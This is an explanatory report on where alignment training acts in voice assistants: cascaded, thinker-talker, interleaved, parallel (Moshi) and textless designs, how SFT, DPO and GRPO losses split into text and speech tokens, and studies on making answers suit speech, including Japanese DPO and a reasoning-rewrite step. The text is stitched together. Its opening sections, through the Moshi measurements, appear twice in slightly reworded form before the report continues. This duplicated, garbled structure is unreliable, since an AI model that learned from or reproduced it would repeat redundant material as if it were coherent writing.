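# Where alignment training acts in cascaded, thinker-talker and end-to-end voice models

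## How voice models produce speech and what preference training changes

Most current voice assistants, which take in speech and answer in speech, use a large language model. This is a neural network that generates a sequence one token at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the network on large amounts of text or audio, then align it by training it further so that its answers become more helpful and less harmful. Much of this alignment is preference training, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

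Alignment training for a chatbot acts on text, but a voice assistant's answer also includes sound, so its developers have to choose where the training acts. They can train only the component that writes the words, train that component and the one that makes the sound separately, or train a single model that produces both. The system's architecture limits which of these they can do.

Language models generate discrete tokens, but a sound wave is continuous. A neural audio codec converts between the two. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes its parts: an encoder cuts the wave into short frames, a quantizer replaces each frame with one or more entries from a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the wave from those entries. The entries are the speech tokens. In many codecs, the first token for a frame carries most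 of the information and further tokens add what it missed. Some models instead use phonetic tokens, which keep the sounds of the language and drop much of the speaker's voice.

Speech needs far more tokens than text. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) presents an open voice model from the lab Kyutai. The model's codec produces 12.5 frames a second with eight codes each, or 100 speech tokens a second. Transcribed as text, a second of spoken English takes three or four tokens.

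### One spoken question, five designs

Suppose a user asks aloud how many ounces are in a pound, and the right reply is "There are sixteen ounces in a pound."

In a **cascade**, three separate systems run in a row. A speech recognizer transcribes the question, a text language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech system voices the reply. The language model never handles speech tokens, even if the text-to-speech system uses them. Developers can therefore align a cascade entirely at the text level, as Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. However, a plain transcript drops the user's tone. In the survey *WavChat*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who says their phone won't turn on. A cheerful tone may mean that a new phone is coming, while a sad one calls for sympathy and repair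 advice. Some cascades partly compensate by giving the language model a representation of the user's emotion, or by having it attach style labels such as "cheerful" or "fast" to its reply to guide the text-to-speech system.

In a **thinker-talker model**, the language model, called the thinker, receives encoded audio instead of a transcript. Alibaba's Qwen Team introduced the design in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). An encoder turns the spoken question into a series of vectors, and from these the thinker writes "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" as text tokens. The talker, a separate transformer, receives the text as the thinker produces it, together with the thinker's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the thinker picks each word. The talker generates speech tokens from both, and a decoder turns those tokens into sound. The talker voices whatever it receives,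 so it would also voice any reasoning trace passed to it. *SHANKS* (2025), a method for reasoning while the user is still talking, keeps the reasoning silent by passing only the response tokens and their hidden states to the talker.

What the thinker passes to the talker varies between models, and this matters for alignment. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker now receives the text itself, along with audio and visual features, instead of the thinker's internal representations of the text. This lets an outside safety filter change the words before the talker voices them. The talker in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) works through a single sequence of alternating text and speech tokens. To reduce skipped words, mispronunciations and garbled numbers, the ratio of speech to text so far may never exceed the ratio for the whole item. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the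 thinker can also put a written speaking instruction before the reply. The thinker and talker have separate weights even when they start out alike. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model whose talker can start as a copy of the thinker's last four layers.

The Qwen reports, like much of the literature, call the Qwen models end-to-end. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a model with one backbone that emits speech tokens itself. There are several ways to build one.

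An **interleaved model** emits a single sequence that alternates between text and speech tokens. After the question, the backbone might produce the text tokens for "There are sixteen", then the speech tokens for those words, then the text tokens for "ounces in a", then their speech tokens. The same layers and weights generate both kinds of token, and each later word has the earlier sounds in its context. VITA-Audio and GLM-4-Voice work this way. Training such a model requires text and speech that line up. According to Arora and colleagues, GLM-4-Voice's developers used a separate model to generate speech tokens from text, while SpiRit-LM's developers used recordings with time-aligned transcripts.

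Moshi is a **parallel model**. It runs in steps of 80 milliseconds, with no turns and no switching. *RetroThinker* (2026) summarizes each step as covering the user's audio, the model's own audio and a text stream of the model's own words. A large network, the Temporal Transformer, compresses everything up to step $s$ into one vector, $z_s$. A single linear layer picks the next text token from $z_s$. A much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then uses $z_s$ and that text token to pick the step's eight speech codes, one after another.

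The reply about ounces takes about 31 steps. The text stream holds the first token of "sixteen" at the step where the word begins. After the word's last token, the stream holds padding until the next word is due, while the speech codes continue. About 65% of the text stream is padding in English conversation. While the user talks, the text stream is all padding and Moshi's audio codes decode to near silence. Défossez and colleagues note that forcing the token that marks the end of padding makes Moshi start talking at once. Moshi's text stream therefore carries both words and timing, and a loss on "text tokens" covers both.

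A **textless model** takes in speech tokens and produces speech tokens. The word "sixteen" never appears in writing, so checking the answer means listening to it or running a speech recognizer over it. The answer is probably wrong, too, as Défossez and colleagues describe the factual knowledge of speech-only models as poor to nonexistent. The usual remedy is to add text again by using a pretrained text model, which supplies knowledge that speech data lacks. Textless models still matter for the comparison because preference training on them can only act on speech tokens. The standard example is Align-SLM, which Wu and colleagues describe as using DPO to make spoken continuations more coherent.

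### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an example response and raises the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before it. The example supplies a target for every position, so every token gets its own correction. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of preference training for voice models, calls this signal dense and describes SFT as typically the most stable of the objectives.

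Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. One of the prompts that Wu and colleagues used to build their training data happens to contain a suitable pair: the rejected reply gives 17 ounces in a pound and the improved reply gives 16. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

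Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the gap between the two ratios grows. This can happen even when both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

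In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates several responses to the same prompt and a reward model scores them, so training needs no ready-made preference pairs. Training makes the tokens in better-scoring responses more likely and those in worse-scoring responses less likely, with limits on the size of each update to keep the model near its starting point. Chen and colleagues sample four spoken replies per prompt and score each from 1 to 5. Each score applies to the whole reply, so every token in it gets the same credit, whether it determines a number in the answer or the sound of a breath.

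Unlike DPO, GRPO needs new responses throughout training, and each one has to be judged. Wu and colleagues chose offline methods such as DPO partly because judging speech during training requires either human listeners, who cannot keep up, or a speech recognizer running all the time.

### How a mixed response splits into text and speech

All three methods work with the probabilities of the tokens in a response. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given its context, so the logarithm is a sum. Sorting the terms of that sum by type gives the expression that Chen and colleagues start from:

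$$\log P_\theta(y^T, y^S \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(y^T_i \mid c^T_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P_\theta(y^S_j \mid c^S_j)$$

The response has $L$ text tokens $y^T_i$ and $M$ speech tokens $y^S_j$, and each $c$ is the context that the architecture lets that token depend on. At Moshi's rate of 100 speech tokens a second, the speech sum for the ounces reply has about 250 terms. The text sum has eight to ten terms in an interleaved model and about 31 in Moshi, where it includes padding tokens. A textless model has only the speech sum. In a cascade, the two sums are for different models, and the language model's training does not include the speech sum.

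The text and speech terms still depend on each other after the split. In an interleaved reply, the probability of "ounces" depends on the speech tokens that voiced "sixteen" just before it. The text sum therefore measures how likely the words are alongside one particular recording of them. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to average over every way of voicing the words, but say this is computationally infeasible.

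Because the total is a sum over tokens, developers can use a mask to keep only the terms for chosen tokens. Keeping only the text terms in the DPO formula gives DPO on text tokens. Wu and colleagues did this after early runs that scored both streams were unstable.

### Tokens scored, weights moved, and what the reward judges

"Text-only alignment" of a voice model can mean that the loss is computed only on text tokens, that training changes only the weights of a text component, or that the judge sees only a transcript. These are separate choices, and published systems combine them in different ways.

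A mask determines which tokens count toward the loss, and one training run can use more than one mask. Chen and colleagues add a GRPO loss on text tokens to an SFT loss on all tokens, with SFT always keeping at least a fifth of the weight. Their preference training, GRPO, therefore leaves out speech tokens, but SFT still trains the model on them.

Which weights move depends on how the network connects. A mask removes terms from the loss, and it freezes nothing. Split the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, in the same way as the likelihood:

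$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(T)} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(S)}$$

Both parts are gradients with respect to the same weights $\theta$. Without the speech part, the text part still updates every weight that helped predict a text token, and in a shared backbone those weights also compute the speech.

Suppose DPO on text tokens trains Moshi to prefer "sixteen" to "seventeen". In Moshi's equations, the gradient runs through the linear layer into the Temporal Transformer, and the resulting update changes $z_s$. The text terms don't update the Depth Transformer's weights. But the Depth Transformer takes $z_s$ as input, so it can pick different speech codes, even for words that stayed the same.

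| Design | Weights that a loss on text tokens moves | How the change reaches the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The text language model | Through the words, and any style labels it writes |
| Thinker-talker | The thinker | Through the words, and through the thinker's internal states where the talker receives them |
| Interleaved | The backbone, which also emits speech tokens | Through the words, and through the layers that compute both |
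| Parallel (Moshi) | The Temporal Transformer and the text output layer | Through the text token, and through $z_s$ |
| Textless | None, since it has no text tokens | No path |

Measurements on Moshi agree with this. Wu and colleagues trained it with DPO on the text stream alone, then counted how many words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens. The count rose from 20.8 to 51.4, so the model paused far less. They also compared a speech recognizer's transcript of the audio with the model's own text, and the word error rate fell from 5.70% to 4.89%. With a second Moshi voice and the same preference data, the error rate rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, which they attributed to a mismatch between that voice and the one in the training audio. I would not rely heavily on the error rates, which are small and come from live conversations that differed between models. The change in pausing is much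 larger, as one would expect when the text stream carries the timing.

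## How voice models produce speech and what preference training changes

A voice assistant takes in speech and answers in speech. Most current ones are built on a large language model, a neural network that generates a sequence one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the network on large amounts of text or audio. Then they align it, which means training it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Much of this alignment work is preference training, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

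Alignment training for a chatbot acts on the text of its answers. A voice assistant's answers also include sound, so its developers have to choose where the training acts. They can train only the component that writes the words, train that component and the one that makes the sound separately, or train a single model that produces both. The architecture limits which of these they can do.

Language models generate discrete tokens, but a sound wave is continuous. A neural audio codec converts between the two. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts: an encoder turns the wave into short frames, a quantizer replaces each frame with one or more entries from a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the wave from those entries, which are called speech tokens. In many codecs, the first token for a frame carries most of the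 information and further tokens add what it missed. Some models instead use phonetic tokens, which keep the sounds of the language but drop much of the speaker's own voice.

Speech needs far more tokens than text. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) presents an open voice model from the lab Kyutai. The model's codec produces 12.5 frames a second with eight codes each, or 100 speech tokens a second, while a second of spoken English takes three or four text tokens. A 2.5-second reply is therefore eight to ten text tokens and about 250 speech tokens.

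### One spoken question, five designs

Suppose a user asks aloud how many ounces are in a pound, and the right reply is "There are sixteen ounces in a pound."

A **cascade** uses three separate systems: a speech recognizer transcribes the question, a text language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech system voices it. The language model never handles speech tokens, even if the text-to-speech system uses them internally, so developers can align a cascade entirely at the text level, as Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. However, a plain transcript omits the user's tone. The survey *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who reports that a phone won't turn on. A cheerful tone may mean a new phone is coming, while a sad one calls for sympathy and repair advice. Some cascades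 partly make up for the missing tone by giving the language model a representation of the user's emotion, or by having it attach style labels such as "cheerful" or "fast" to its reply for the text-to-speech system to follow.

In a **thinker-talker model**, the language model receives the spoken question as vectors instead of a transcript. Alibaba's Qwen Team introduced the design in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). An encoder produces the vectors, and the language model, called the thinker, writes "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" as text tokens. The talker, a separate transformer, receives the text as the thinker produces it, along with the thinker's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the thinker picks each word. The talker generates speech tokens from both, and a decoder turns those tokens into sound. The talker voices whatever it receives, so it would also read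 a reasoning trace aloud. *SHANKS* (2025), a method for reasoning while the user is still talking, keeps the reasoning silent by passing only the response tokens and their hidden states to the talker.

Models differ in what the thinker passes to the talker, and this matters for alignment. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker receives the text itself, along with audio and visual features, rather than the thinker's internal representations of the text, as it did before. The change was made so that an outside safety filter can edit the words before the talker voices them. The talker in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) processes text and speech tokens in a single sequence, where the ratio of speech to text so far may never exceed the ratio for the whole item. This rule is meant to reduce skipped words, mispronunciations and garbled numbers. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026),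 the thinker can also put a written speaking instruction before the reply. The thinker and talker have separate weights even when they start out alike. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), on a small open model, describes a talker that can start as a copy of the thinker's last four layers.

The Qwen reports and much of the literature call the Qwen models end-to-end. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a model with one backbone that emits speech tokens itself. There are several ways to build one.

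An **interleaved model** emits a single sequence that alternates between text and speech tokens. After the question, the backbone might produce text tokens for "There are sixteen", then speech tokens for those words, then text tokens for "ounces in a", then more speech tokens. The same layers and weights generate both the words and their sounds, and each later word has the earlier sounds in its context. VITA-Audio and GLM-4-Voice work this way. Training such a model requires aligned text and speech. According to Arora and colleagues, GLM-4-Voice's developers generated speech tokens from text with a separate model, while SpiRit-LM's developers used recordings with time-aligned transcripts.

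Moshi is a **parallel model**, with no turns and no switching. It runs in steps of 80 milliseconds. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), each step covers the user's audio, the model's own audio and a text stream of the model's own words. A large network, the Temporal Transformer, compresses everything before step $s$ into one vector, $z_s$. A single linear layer picks the next text token from $z_s$. Then a much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, uses $z_s$ and that text token to pick the step's eight speech codes, one after another.

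The reply about ounces takes about 31 steps. The text stream holds the first token of "sixteen" in the step where the word begins. After the word's last token, the stream holds padding until the next word is due, while Moshi keeps producing speech codes. In English conversation, about 65% of the text stream is padding. While the user talks and Moshi stays silent, the text stream is all padding and the audio codes decode to near silence. Défossez and colleagues note that forcing the token that marks the end of padding makes Moshi start talking at once. The text stream therefore carries timing as well as words, and a loss on "text tokens" covers both.

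A **textless model** takes speech tokens as input and produces speech tokens as output. The answer "sixteen" never appears as text, so checking it requires listening to it or running a speech recognizer. The answer may well be wrong, too, since Défossez and colleagues describe the factual knowledge of speech-only models as poor to nonexistent. The usual remedy is to bring in a pretrained text model, which supplies knowledge that speech data lacks. Textless models are still useful for the comparison because preference training on them can only act on speech tokens. For example, Wu and colleagues report that Align-SLM used DPO to make spoken continuations more coherent.

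### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an example response and raises the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before it. The example supplies the correct token at every position, so the model gets a training signal for each one. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of preference training for voice models, calls this signal dense and describes SFT as typically the most stable objective.

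Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. One of the prompts that Wu and colleagues used to build their training data happens to contain a suitable pair: the original reply gives 17 ounces in a pound and the improved reply gives 16. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

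Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. It can therefore fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops by a larger factor.

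In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates several responses to the same prompt, so training needs no ready-made pairs. A reward model scores the responses, and training makes the tokens of the better-scoring ones more likely and those of the worse-scoring ones less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the model near its starting point. Chen and colleagues sample four spoken replies per prompt and score them on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score applies to the whole reply, so every token gets the same credit, whether it determined a number in the answer or the sound of a breath.

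GRPO needs new responses throughout training and a way to judge each one. Wu and colleagues chose offline methods such as DPO partly because judging speech during training requires either human listeners, who cannot keep up, or a speech recognizer running all the time.

### How a mixed response splits into text and speech

All three methods work with the probabilities of the tokens in a response. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given its context, so the logarithm is a sum. Sorting the terms of that sum by type gives the expression that Chen and colleagues start from:

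$$\log P_\theta(y^T, y^S \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(y^T_i \mid c^T_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P_\theta(y^S_j \mid c^S_j)$$

The response has $L$ text tokens $y^T_i$ and $M$ speech tokens $y^S_j$, and each $c$ is the context the architecture lets that token depend on. At Moshi's rate of 100 speech tokens a second, the speech sum for the ounces reply has about 250 terms. The text sum has eight to ten terms in an interleaved model and about 31 in Moshi, including padding tokens. A textless model has only the speech sum. In a cascade, the two sums belong to different models, so the language model's training does not include the speech sum.

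The terms still depend on each other after the split. In an interleaved reply, the probability of "ounces" depends on the speech tokens for "sixteen" just before it. The text sum therefore measures how likely the words are alongside one particular recording of them. Ideally, Wu and colleagues would have averaged over every way of voicing the words, but that is computationally infeasible.

Because the total is a sum, developers can drop some of its terms. A token mask keeps only the terms for chosen tokens, and using only the text terms in the DPO formula gives DPO on text tokens. Wu and colleagues did this after finding that training was unstable in early runs that scored both streams.

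### Tokens scored, weights moved, and what the reward judges

"Text-only alignment" of a voice model can mean that the loss covers only text tokens, that training updates only a text component's weights, or that the judge sees only a transcript. These are separate choices, and published systems combine them in different ways.

The mask determines which tokens a loss scores, and one training run can use more than one mask. Chen and colleagues add a GRPO loss on text tokens to an SFT loss on all tokens, and SFT always keeps at least a fifth of the weight. Their training therefore still includes speech tokens through SFT, although the preference loss excludes them.

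Which weights move depends on how the network connects. A mask removes terms from the loss, and it freezes nothing. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training pushes the weights, splits in the same way as the likelihood:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(T)} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(S)}$$

The text and speech parts are both gradients with respect to the same weights $\theta$. Dropping the speech part leaves the text part, which still changes the weights that helped predict text tokens. In a shared backbone, those weights also compute the speech.

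Suppose DPO on text tokens trains Moshi to favor "sixteen" over "seventeen". In Moshi's equations, the gradient passes through the linear layer into the Temporal Transformer, and the update changes $z_s$. No gradient from the text terms reaches the Depth Transformer, so they don't change its weights. But the Depth Transformer takes $z_s$ as input, so it can pick different speech codes, even for words that stayed the same.

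| Design | Weights that a loss on text tokens moves | How the change reaches the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The text language model | Through the words, and any style labels it writes |
| Thinker-talker | The thinker | Through the words, and through the thinker's internal states where the talker receives them |
| Interleaved | The backbone, which also emits speech tokens | Through the words, and through the layers that compute both |
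| Parallel (Moshi) | The Temporal Transformer and the text output layer | Through the text token, and through $z_s$ |
| Textless | None, since it has no text tokens | No path |

Measurements on Moshi fit this account. Wu and colleagues trained it with DPO on the text stream alone, then counted how many words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens. The count rose from 20.8 to 51.4, so the model paused far less. They also compared a speech recognizer's transcript of the audio with the model's own text, and the word error rate fell from 5.70% to 4.89%. It rose from 3.78% to 5.88% when they used the same preference data with a second Moshi voice, which they attribute to a mismatch between that voice and the one in the training audio. The error rates deserve little weight because the differences are small and come from live conversations that were not the same for each model. The change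 in pausing is much larger, and it is expected when the text stream carries the timing.

Developers can train a thinker-talker model for spoken conversation without changing the talker's weights. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the thinker, the part that writes text. The training rewards, among other things, natural responses to spoken questions and consistent answers whether the question arrives as text or audio.

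Developers also choose what the reward measures. Wu and colleagues had a language model, Mistral Large 2, grade timestamped transcripts of real conversations with Moshi. One of its criteria was tone, which it had to infer from the words. When it wrote a better reply, a text-to-speech system voiced it, while the rejected reply could keep Moshi's original audio. Although nobody had compared how the two replies sounded, a loss on speech tokens would have pushed the model towards the synthetic audio and away from its own.

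The method of Chen and colleagues has the opposite mismatch. Their reward model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the decoded audio of each reply, but the preference loss scores only the text tokens. If a reply about ounces scores low because its delivery is flat, training makes its words less likely, even though they were right. Their DPO baselines combine content and sound by design. The preferred reply is the one out of eight attempts with the highest average of a content score and a sound score, and one baseline applies that preference only to text tokens.

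Developers of voice models can apply alignment training in one of three ways. They can align only the component that writes the words and let the voice follow the text. They can align the text component and train the speech decoder separately, each with its own data and objective. Or they can train a single model on text and speech together, so the same training shapes both the words and the sound.

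## The case for training only the text module

Training only the text module takes the least extra work of these options, because a developer who has aligned a chatbot already has most of the tools. Preference data, reward models and the language models that grade answers all work on text, while speech is harder to judge. Some text rewards don't need a model. *Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) scores how well an answer suits a text-to-speech system using pattern-matching rules that penalize symbols, abbreviations, web addresses and badly formatted prices. On 405 answers from a simulated coffee-shop assistant, the rules ranked five systems in the same order as a much slower test that turned each answer into audio, transcribed it and counted the errors.

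The text plan also exists before the speech, so a filter can correct an error such as "seventeen ounces in a pound" before it is spoken. The filter needs at least a phrase to judge, so this adds a short delay. In *From Text to Voice*, a study of voice agents that call software tools, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that after a failure, a cascade's transcripts make it easier to tell whether the recognizer misheard or the language model chose the wrong tool.

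Training the language model in a cascade can't damage the voice, because a separate system produces it. The voice is less protected in a thinker-talker model. The talker described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* still takes audio and visual features from the thinker, so training the thinker could change the voice. Anyone who trains such a thinker should compare recordings from before and after.

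A cascade can also use whichever text model is best aligned at the time. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 simulated customer-service scenarios, five times each. Its faithfulness score measures whether an agent sticks to its instructions, company policy and tool results. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.75, while the best of three speech-to-speech systems scored 0.36. But a cascade with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.27, and the systems use different language models, so architecture doesn't explain the whole gap.

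### Training the thinker of Qwen3-Omni

Thinker-talker models allow text-only training without giving up audio input. One public recipe, verl-omni's *Qwen3-Omni Thinker GSPO Trainer*, does this with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update by how much the probability of the whole response has changed, rather than token by token. The recipe does not train the talker, its speech-code predictor, the waveform decoder, or the audio and vision encoders. The smaller version runs on four H800 GPUs and trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the thinker's attention layers while the original weights stay fixed. Another version updates all of the thinker's weights on 16 Ascend processors.

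At each training step of the smaller version, the thinker writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. Over 578 steps, the average reward rose from about 0.93 to 0.97, and accuracy on held-out problems reached 96.9%. Another variant gives the thinker a question, an image and an audio clip, then rewards it for choosing the right answer from four options. The thinker can therefore learn from sound even though the reward is based only on its text output.

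All of these are text scores, and the GSM8K gain is small because the model already scored high. The recipe also shows how text rewards can make output harder to speak. For a set of school math problems with images, part of the reward depends on putting the answer in a LaTeX box between markup tags. This format helps the grading program, but a talker that received the same text would have to read the markup aloud or infer what to skip.

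### Answers written for reading

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 questions of the kind people might ask a voice assistant. Some annotators read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice, and both groups rated them from 0 to 2. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy barely differed. Listeners gave lower ratings than readers for length (1.44 compared with 1.70) and amount of information (1.59 compared with 1.72), mostly because they found the answers too long and too full of information. Listeners can't skim a list or go back to a formula as readers can.

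Existing preference data favors features of writing such as long responses, bullet lists and code, as Wu and colleagues point out, and this weakens the argument for reusing it. Judging by the ratings from Cho and colleagues, preferences about facts should carry over to speech, but preferences about length and layout can teach the model to answer in ways that don't suit speech.

Prompting a model to write for listeners may fix much of this. With a prompt based on advice for radio presenters, GPT-4's answers shrank from 182 words to 37 and lost nearly all of their unpronounceable characters. Cho and colleagues also collected SpeechPref, about 20,000 pairs of answers that annotators compared only by listening, and used it to train two open models with 7 billion parameters. Training and prompting together worked better than either alone, but listeners still preferred the prompted GPT-4 to the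 best trained model.

Smaller models need more than a prompt to write text suited to speech. When Thonet and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the price of a slice of banana bread, it wrote "$3.45" even when the prompt asked for speech-friendly text. Their preferred method, FaST, learns a reward from 40 human-readable features, such as spelled-out numbers and a conversational tone, then fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers. In a listening test, 14 raters scored answers from 0 to 100. FaST averaged 68, DPO 56 and prompting 51, compared with 95 for the reference answers. FaST still wrote the price as "three point forty-five dollars", which contains no symbols but isn't how people say a price.

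### DPO toward spoken Japanese

Written and spoken Japanese differ more than written and spoken English. Speakers use polite verb forms, simpler sentences and sentence-final particles that signal their intent, so a correct written answer can sound robotic or socially awkward when read aloud. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write Japanese suited to speech. The model takes in speech through an audio encoder and writes text with Sarashina-7B, a Japanese language model. A separate text-to-speech system would then read the text aloud.

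For preference pairs, they translated SpeechPref into Japanese and added instructions and small talk from two other datasets. For these additions the model wrote several answers to each prompt. A larger language model scored the answers to the instructions from 0 to 100 for suitability as speech. A pair of these entered the training set only if the better answer scored at least 90 and more than one and a half times as much as the worse one. The loss combines DPO with SFT on the preferred answers:

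$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

They tried values of $w$ from 0.5 to 0.99. Higher values mostly gave better spoken answers, which suggests that the contrast between the two styles taught the model more than good examples alone. Apart from the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model, they updated only the normalization weights and the attention key and query weights. They reasoned that a new style requires the model to attend to different things but doesn't require new knowledge.

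They tested the model on 36 tasks from Elyza, a standard Japanese benchmark, that make sense as spoken requests. For a speech version, SpokenElyza, a language model rewrote the reference answers, and a native speaker listened to each one and corrected it. Two answers were still too long, so those tasks were dropped, leaving 34. Another language model graded the model's responses from 1 to 5. On SpokenElyza, 3 means accurate but in written style, and 4 means natural spoken Japanese.

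| Model | SpokenElyza | Elyza (written) | Words per spoken-test answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.91 | 3.97 | 326 |
| With a spoken-style prompt | 2.94 | not reported | 66 |
| After DPO and SFT | 2.97 | 3.78 | 302 |
| After DPO and SFT, with the prompt | 3.44 | not reported | 78 |

The prompt alone shortened the answers by four fifths but barely changed the score. Zhao and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt cut too much. Training alone changed little. The prompt and training together raised the score by half a point to 3.44, which is still closer to "written style" than to "spoken style".

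General instruction following fell by about 5%, from 3.97 to 3.78. Training the top four layers of the language model instead lowered it by 9%. Across 36 tasks, a drop of 0.19 comes to about seven points in total, so a few bad answers could account for it. The written test also ran without the spoken-style prompt, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The 5% drop therefore applies to a model that had barely changed how it talks, and the version that sounds better has no score on the written test.

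### A rewriting step between reasoning and voice

Speech-friendly training hurts answers more on harder questions. Language models do better on math when they work through the problem in writing, and a model trained to give short spoken answers skips those steps. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the job among three models, of which only the second needs training. A reasoning model writes out its solution in any format, a second language model called the verbalizer turns it into speakable sentences, and a text-to-speech system voices those.

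In the simplest version, the verbalizer waits for the full solution. The faster version, REVERT, starts while the reasoning model is still generating the solution. It reads the solution in pieces, split at line breaks for example, and after each piece it generates one token that means either "keep reading" or "start speaking". After a "start speaking" token, it summarizes what it has read since it last spoke, sends the summary to the text-to-speech system and goes back to reading.

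Woo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to make the training data. It solved about 11,500 math and general-knowledge questions, summarized each solution for listening, and placed each part of the summary right after the reasoning it covers. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on the results using SFT, with no preference pairs. The model is trained to predict the spoken summaries and, everywhere else, the "keep reading" token.

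The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoning model. SciBench contains college-level science problems, which the verbalizer never saw in training. Word counts and times are from GSM8K. Each time is the median wait before the system starts writing its first spoken passage plus the median time it takes to write that passage, excluding speech synthesis.

| Method | GSM8K | SciBench | Words | Time to first speakable text |
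|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full reasoning aloud | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 | 0.6 s |
| Prompt for speech-friendly answers | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 | 0.5 s |
| Fine-tune for speech-friendly answers | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 | 0.5 s |
| Reason, then rewrite | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 | 8.5 s |
| REVERT | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 | 3.2 s |

Fine-tuning the reasoning model to talk like a person lowered its GSM8K score by 24 points and its SciBench score by more than half. With the rewriting step, the model kept its original GSM8K accuracy. The Japanese result may hide a similar loss, because the Elyza tasks measure general instruction following and may not show how shorter answers harm long calculations.

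Rewriting adds delay. REVERT begins the first spoken passage after 2.72 seconds, down from 8.08 when waiting for the full solution, but this is still about five times as long as the wait when the reasoning is read aloud. Woo and colleagues suggest covering the gap with a phrase such as "Let me think", which suits a physics problem better than a question about the price of a coffee. For short answers, it makes more sense to train the text model. When Thonet and colleagues added a second pass to clean up Qwen3-4B's coffee-shop answers, generation time rose from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds. FaST scored nearly as high on speech-friendliness in 1.6 seconds.

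REVERT's advantage was smaller in listener ratings than in word counts. On 20 GSM8K answers with three raters each, REVERT scored higher than the full reasoning on conciseness (4.45 to 3.72 out of 5) but lower on ease of understanding (4.23 to 4.48), and the two roughly tied overall. A good text-to-speech system may handle written-style text better than the number of symbols would suggest. On SciBench, where the reasoning is full of equations, REVERT scored higher overall (4.28 to 4.08).

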